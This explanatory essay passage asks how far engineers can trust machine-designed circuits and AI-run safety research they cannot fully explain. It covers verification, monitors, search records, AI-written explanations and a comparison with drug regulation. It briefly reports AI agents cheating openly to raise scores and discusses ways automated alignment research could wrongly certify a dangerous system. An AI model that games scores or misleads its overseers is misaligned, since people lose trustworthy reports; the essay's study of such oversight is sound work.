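Engineers can sometimes answer a safety question without explaining the whole design. Thompson and Layzell couldn't explain how the tone circuit measured time, but they concluded that it was unlikely to develop slow faults because its input kept resetting its gates. An amplifier can start to oscillate if the metal part attached to it has the wrong electrical properties at some frequency, perhaps one far from the intended signal. An engineer can check for this by measuring the part across the relevant frequencies, without knowing which tiles are responsible.

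Software verifiers do something similar for neural networks. As Hadad and colleagues explain, the user specifies a range of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the verifier determines whether any input in the range produces an unsafe output. Some verifiers give exact answers for networks built from simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Others save time by calculating limits on the output that may be wider than the true range.

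For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1) for inputs from 0 to 3. The output always lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that treats the two terms separately calculates that the first lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so it puts the output between −2 and 3. This is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 4, but not that it never exceeds 2, even though both are true.

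The main difficulty is choosing the questions. Thompson and Layzell asked about slow faults because they knew that feedback can cause them. An analyst who didn't know this might not have asked. Stating a question exactly can also be hard. For example, "the program never misleads a customer" is harder to define than "the output voltage stays below 5 volts".

### Surrounding the artifact with a simpler mechanism

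Thompson and Layzell also suggested placing a complex circuit inside an error-recovering framework. A simpler mechanism, which engineers might be able to verify formally, detects failures and resets the circuit to a safe state. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller fails once in 1,000 hours and the mechanism catches 99 per cent of the failures. An uncaught failure then occurs about once in 100,000 hours. Confirming that rate by direct testing would take far longer than confirming a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours.

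A monitor has to recognise a failure without doing the whole job itself. This is easy when the program sorts a list, because the monitor only has to check that the items are in order and that none is missing or added. It is much harder when the program diagnoses illnesses, because reliably recognising a wrong diagnosis requires much of the same medical knowledge as making a correct one.

A reset also helps with only some faults. It can clear a bad internal state, but an input that always causes the failure will cause it again after the reset. An aircraft in flight can't stop while its controller restarts, so it needs a backup that can fly it. Thompson and Layzell noted that such frameworks become more practical as engineers learn more about how the circuit can fail, so a monitor does not remove the need for analysis.

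### Keeping the history of the search

Most searches discard nearly everything they produce, but a saved record can show where a feature came from. Studying the tone circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency revealed more about the mechanism than simulating the final circuit did. Pelleriti and colleagues saved the complete records of 121 program searches, including 10,672 different programs, their scores and the prompts that produced them. Each search ran for 100 iterations, but the chain of ancestors from the winning program back to the starting program had a median length of only 6 for mathematical tasks and 4 for programming contests. To learn how a winning program arose, an analyst may therefore need to read only a few changes.

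The records also show that a higher score does not always come from a new idea. The most common change was adjusting a number in the program, though structural changes and efficiency improvements were more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Because Pelleriti and colleagues saved everything needed to rerun a step, they could adjust the numbers in an earlier program and see how much of the later improvement this reproduced.

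A complete record can be too long to use. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research by AI agents at the organisation Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when.

### Having AI write the explanation

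In November 2026, nearly two years after the Princeton group's machine-designed chips attracted wide attention, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) tested whether a language model could explain the layouts of such chips. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 each layout as a grid of text characters, along with reference data on a few simple shapes, but no calculator, simulator or other tools. The model had to predict each layout's electrical behaviour and describe an equivalent circuit, which is a diagram of standard components that should behave like the metal.

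The model traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, apart from missing one isolated tile. Zhou and Sengupta scored its predictions by the reflection coefficient, which describes how a part reflects a signal:

Γ = (*Z* − 50) / (*Z* + 50)

Here *Z* is the part's impedance, its opposition to an alternating signal, in ohms. It is a complex number because the part can change the signal's timing as well as its strength. For one design at 40 GHz, a full simulation gave 2.2 + 6.2*i* ohms and the model predicted 6.3 + 9.3*i*. The corresponding values of Γ differ by about 0.17, whereas a guess of 50 ohms would be off by 0.92. Across the eight designs from a genetic algorithm and all five test frequencies, the model's average error in Γ was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for always guessing 50 ohms.

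Zhou and Sengupta then simulated the equivalent circuits exactly as the model had described them. This showed that most of the error came from misreading the layout rather than from arithmetic. The model tended to place features of the response about 16 per cent too low in frequency, and it estimated the intended operating frequency to within 15 per cent for only three of the eight designs. But it did better on randomly filled grids than on the designed ones, so it was not merely recognising familiar designs.

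In a second experiment, the model had to repair seven designs that failed their specifications. It could change up to twelve tiles and request five simulations. It improved all seven designs and brought five within specification. In one case, it identified a large area of metal connected only to ground and proposed changing two tiles to connect it to the signal path instead. It predicted that this would reduce the loss from 0.799 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.456.

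A prediction that specific is good evidence that the model understood the relevant part of the layout. The repairs as a whole are weaker evidence, because Zhou and Sengupta did not test whether random changes or an ordinary search with the same limits would have done as well. The model also underestimated the loss at 80 GHz, typically predicting only about three-quarters of the actual value.

A reading took a median of 16 minutes and cost $2.20, so a rough explanation of these layouts is now cheap. Such an explanation is useful because the simulator shows when it is wrong. Researchers have similarly graded AI-written descriptions of neurons by whether they predict the neurons' activity. Mathematicians could certify the Riemann proof without trusting Claude because separate software checked every step, but no comparable software can certify an explanation.

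### When nobody can easily check the work

AI companies also want AI agents to do safety research, where a mistaken conclusion could lead people to trust a dangerous system. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on the parts of this work that are easiest to measure. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). They proposed training methods, ran them, and used the scores to improve their next proposals.

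The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 40 to 91 per cent would have closed 51 points of a 60-point gap, or 85 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined several tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable.

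For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. Chen and colleagues caution against reading too much into this comparison, because the 28 researchers who contributed ideas could not revise them after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

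To keep the agents' work understandable, the experiment also required each agent to write a short paper describing its method before training a model. The system locked the paper before any results came in, so the agent could not invent a justification afterwards. A second AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. These checks give readers a dependable account of what the agent did, though not of why the method worked.

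Much safety research has no score for an automated search to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge which of two research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' ratings differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

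Random guessing would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8. The best model got about 55, so even its result could be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded. A reader on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model did little reasoning and had no web search. More time might have changed both results. Still, the contrast with Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that current agents are much more dependable when they can measure whether they have succeeded.

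*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI-run safety research could make a dangerous system look safe even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. A company would judge a system by combining many research results, each somewhat uncertain. A post about the paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explains that errors in these results may be related, because the agents share training data and the studies share assumptions. For example, five studies might each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly finding a system safe. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if the errors all come from one shared assumption. In the second case, asking more copies of the same model to check the work would not help much.

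### Whether to require understanding before use

People who oppose requiring an explanation often point to medicines. Doctors have used lithium for bipolar disorder and general anaesthetics for surgery for decades, although scientists still don't fully know how either works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane explained its main action only in 1971. Drug regulators require evidence that a medicine is safe and effective enough for its intended use, but not a complete explanation of how it works. If they had required one, many patients would have gone without useful treatments. On this view, an unexplained circuit or program that passes demanding tests should also be accepted without a complete explanation.

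Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany as a sedative in 1957, although its maker had not properly tested its effects in pregnancy. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its withdrawal in 1961. Better testing could have prevented this without anyone knowing how the drug worked, which scientists began to work out in detail only in 2010. But someone would have had to think of testing it in pregnancy, and knowing how a drug works can suggest which tests matter.

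Even large drug trials miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, and can restrict or withdraw a drug. An overseer who approves an unexplained program needs a similar way to notice failures and stop the program.

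The comparison with drugs is weaker for software that changes often or faces attackers. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while a developer may replace an AI model every few months, and old test results may not apply to the new one. Attackers also search for inputs that make a program fail, even rare ones, and patients don't do this with drugs. A single fault can affect every copy of a program at once, before anyone has time to respond.

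Requiring engineers to understand every design found by automated search would be too strict for a radio part whose behaviour they can measure at every relevant frequency. The requirement is easier to justify for a system that controls something dangerous, meets conditions its tests did not cover, and can't safely be stopped. Even then, it could be limited to the parts that could cause serious harm, since a full explanation might take far more work and add little to safety.
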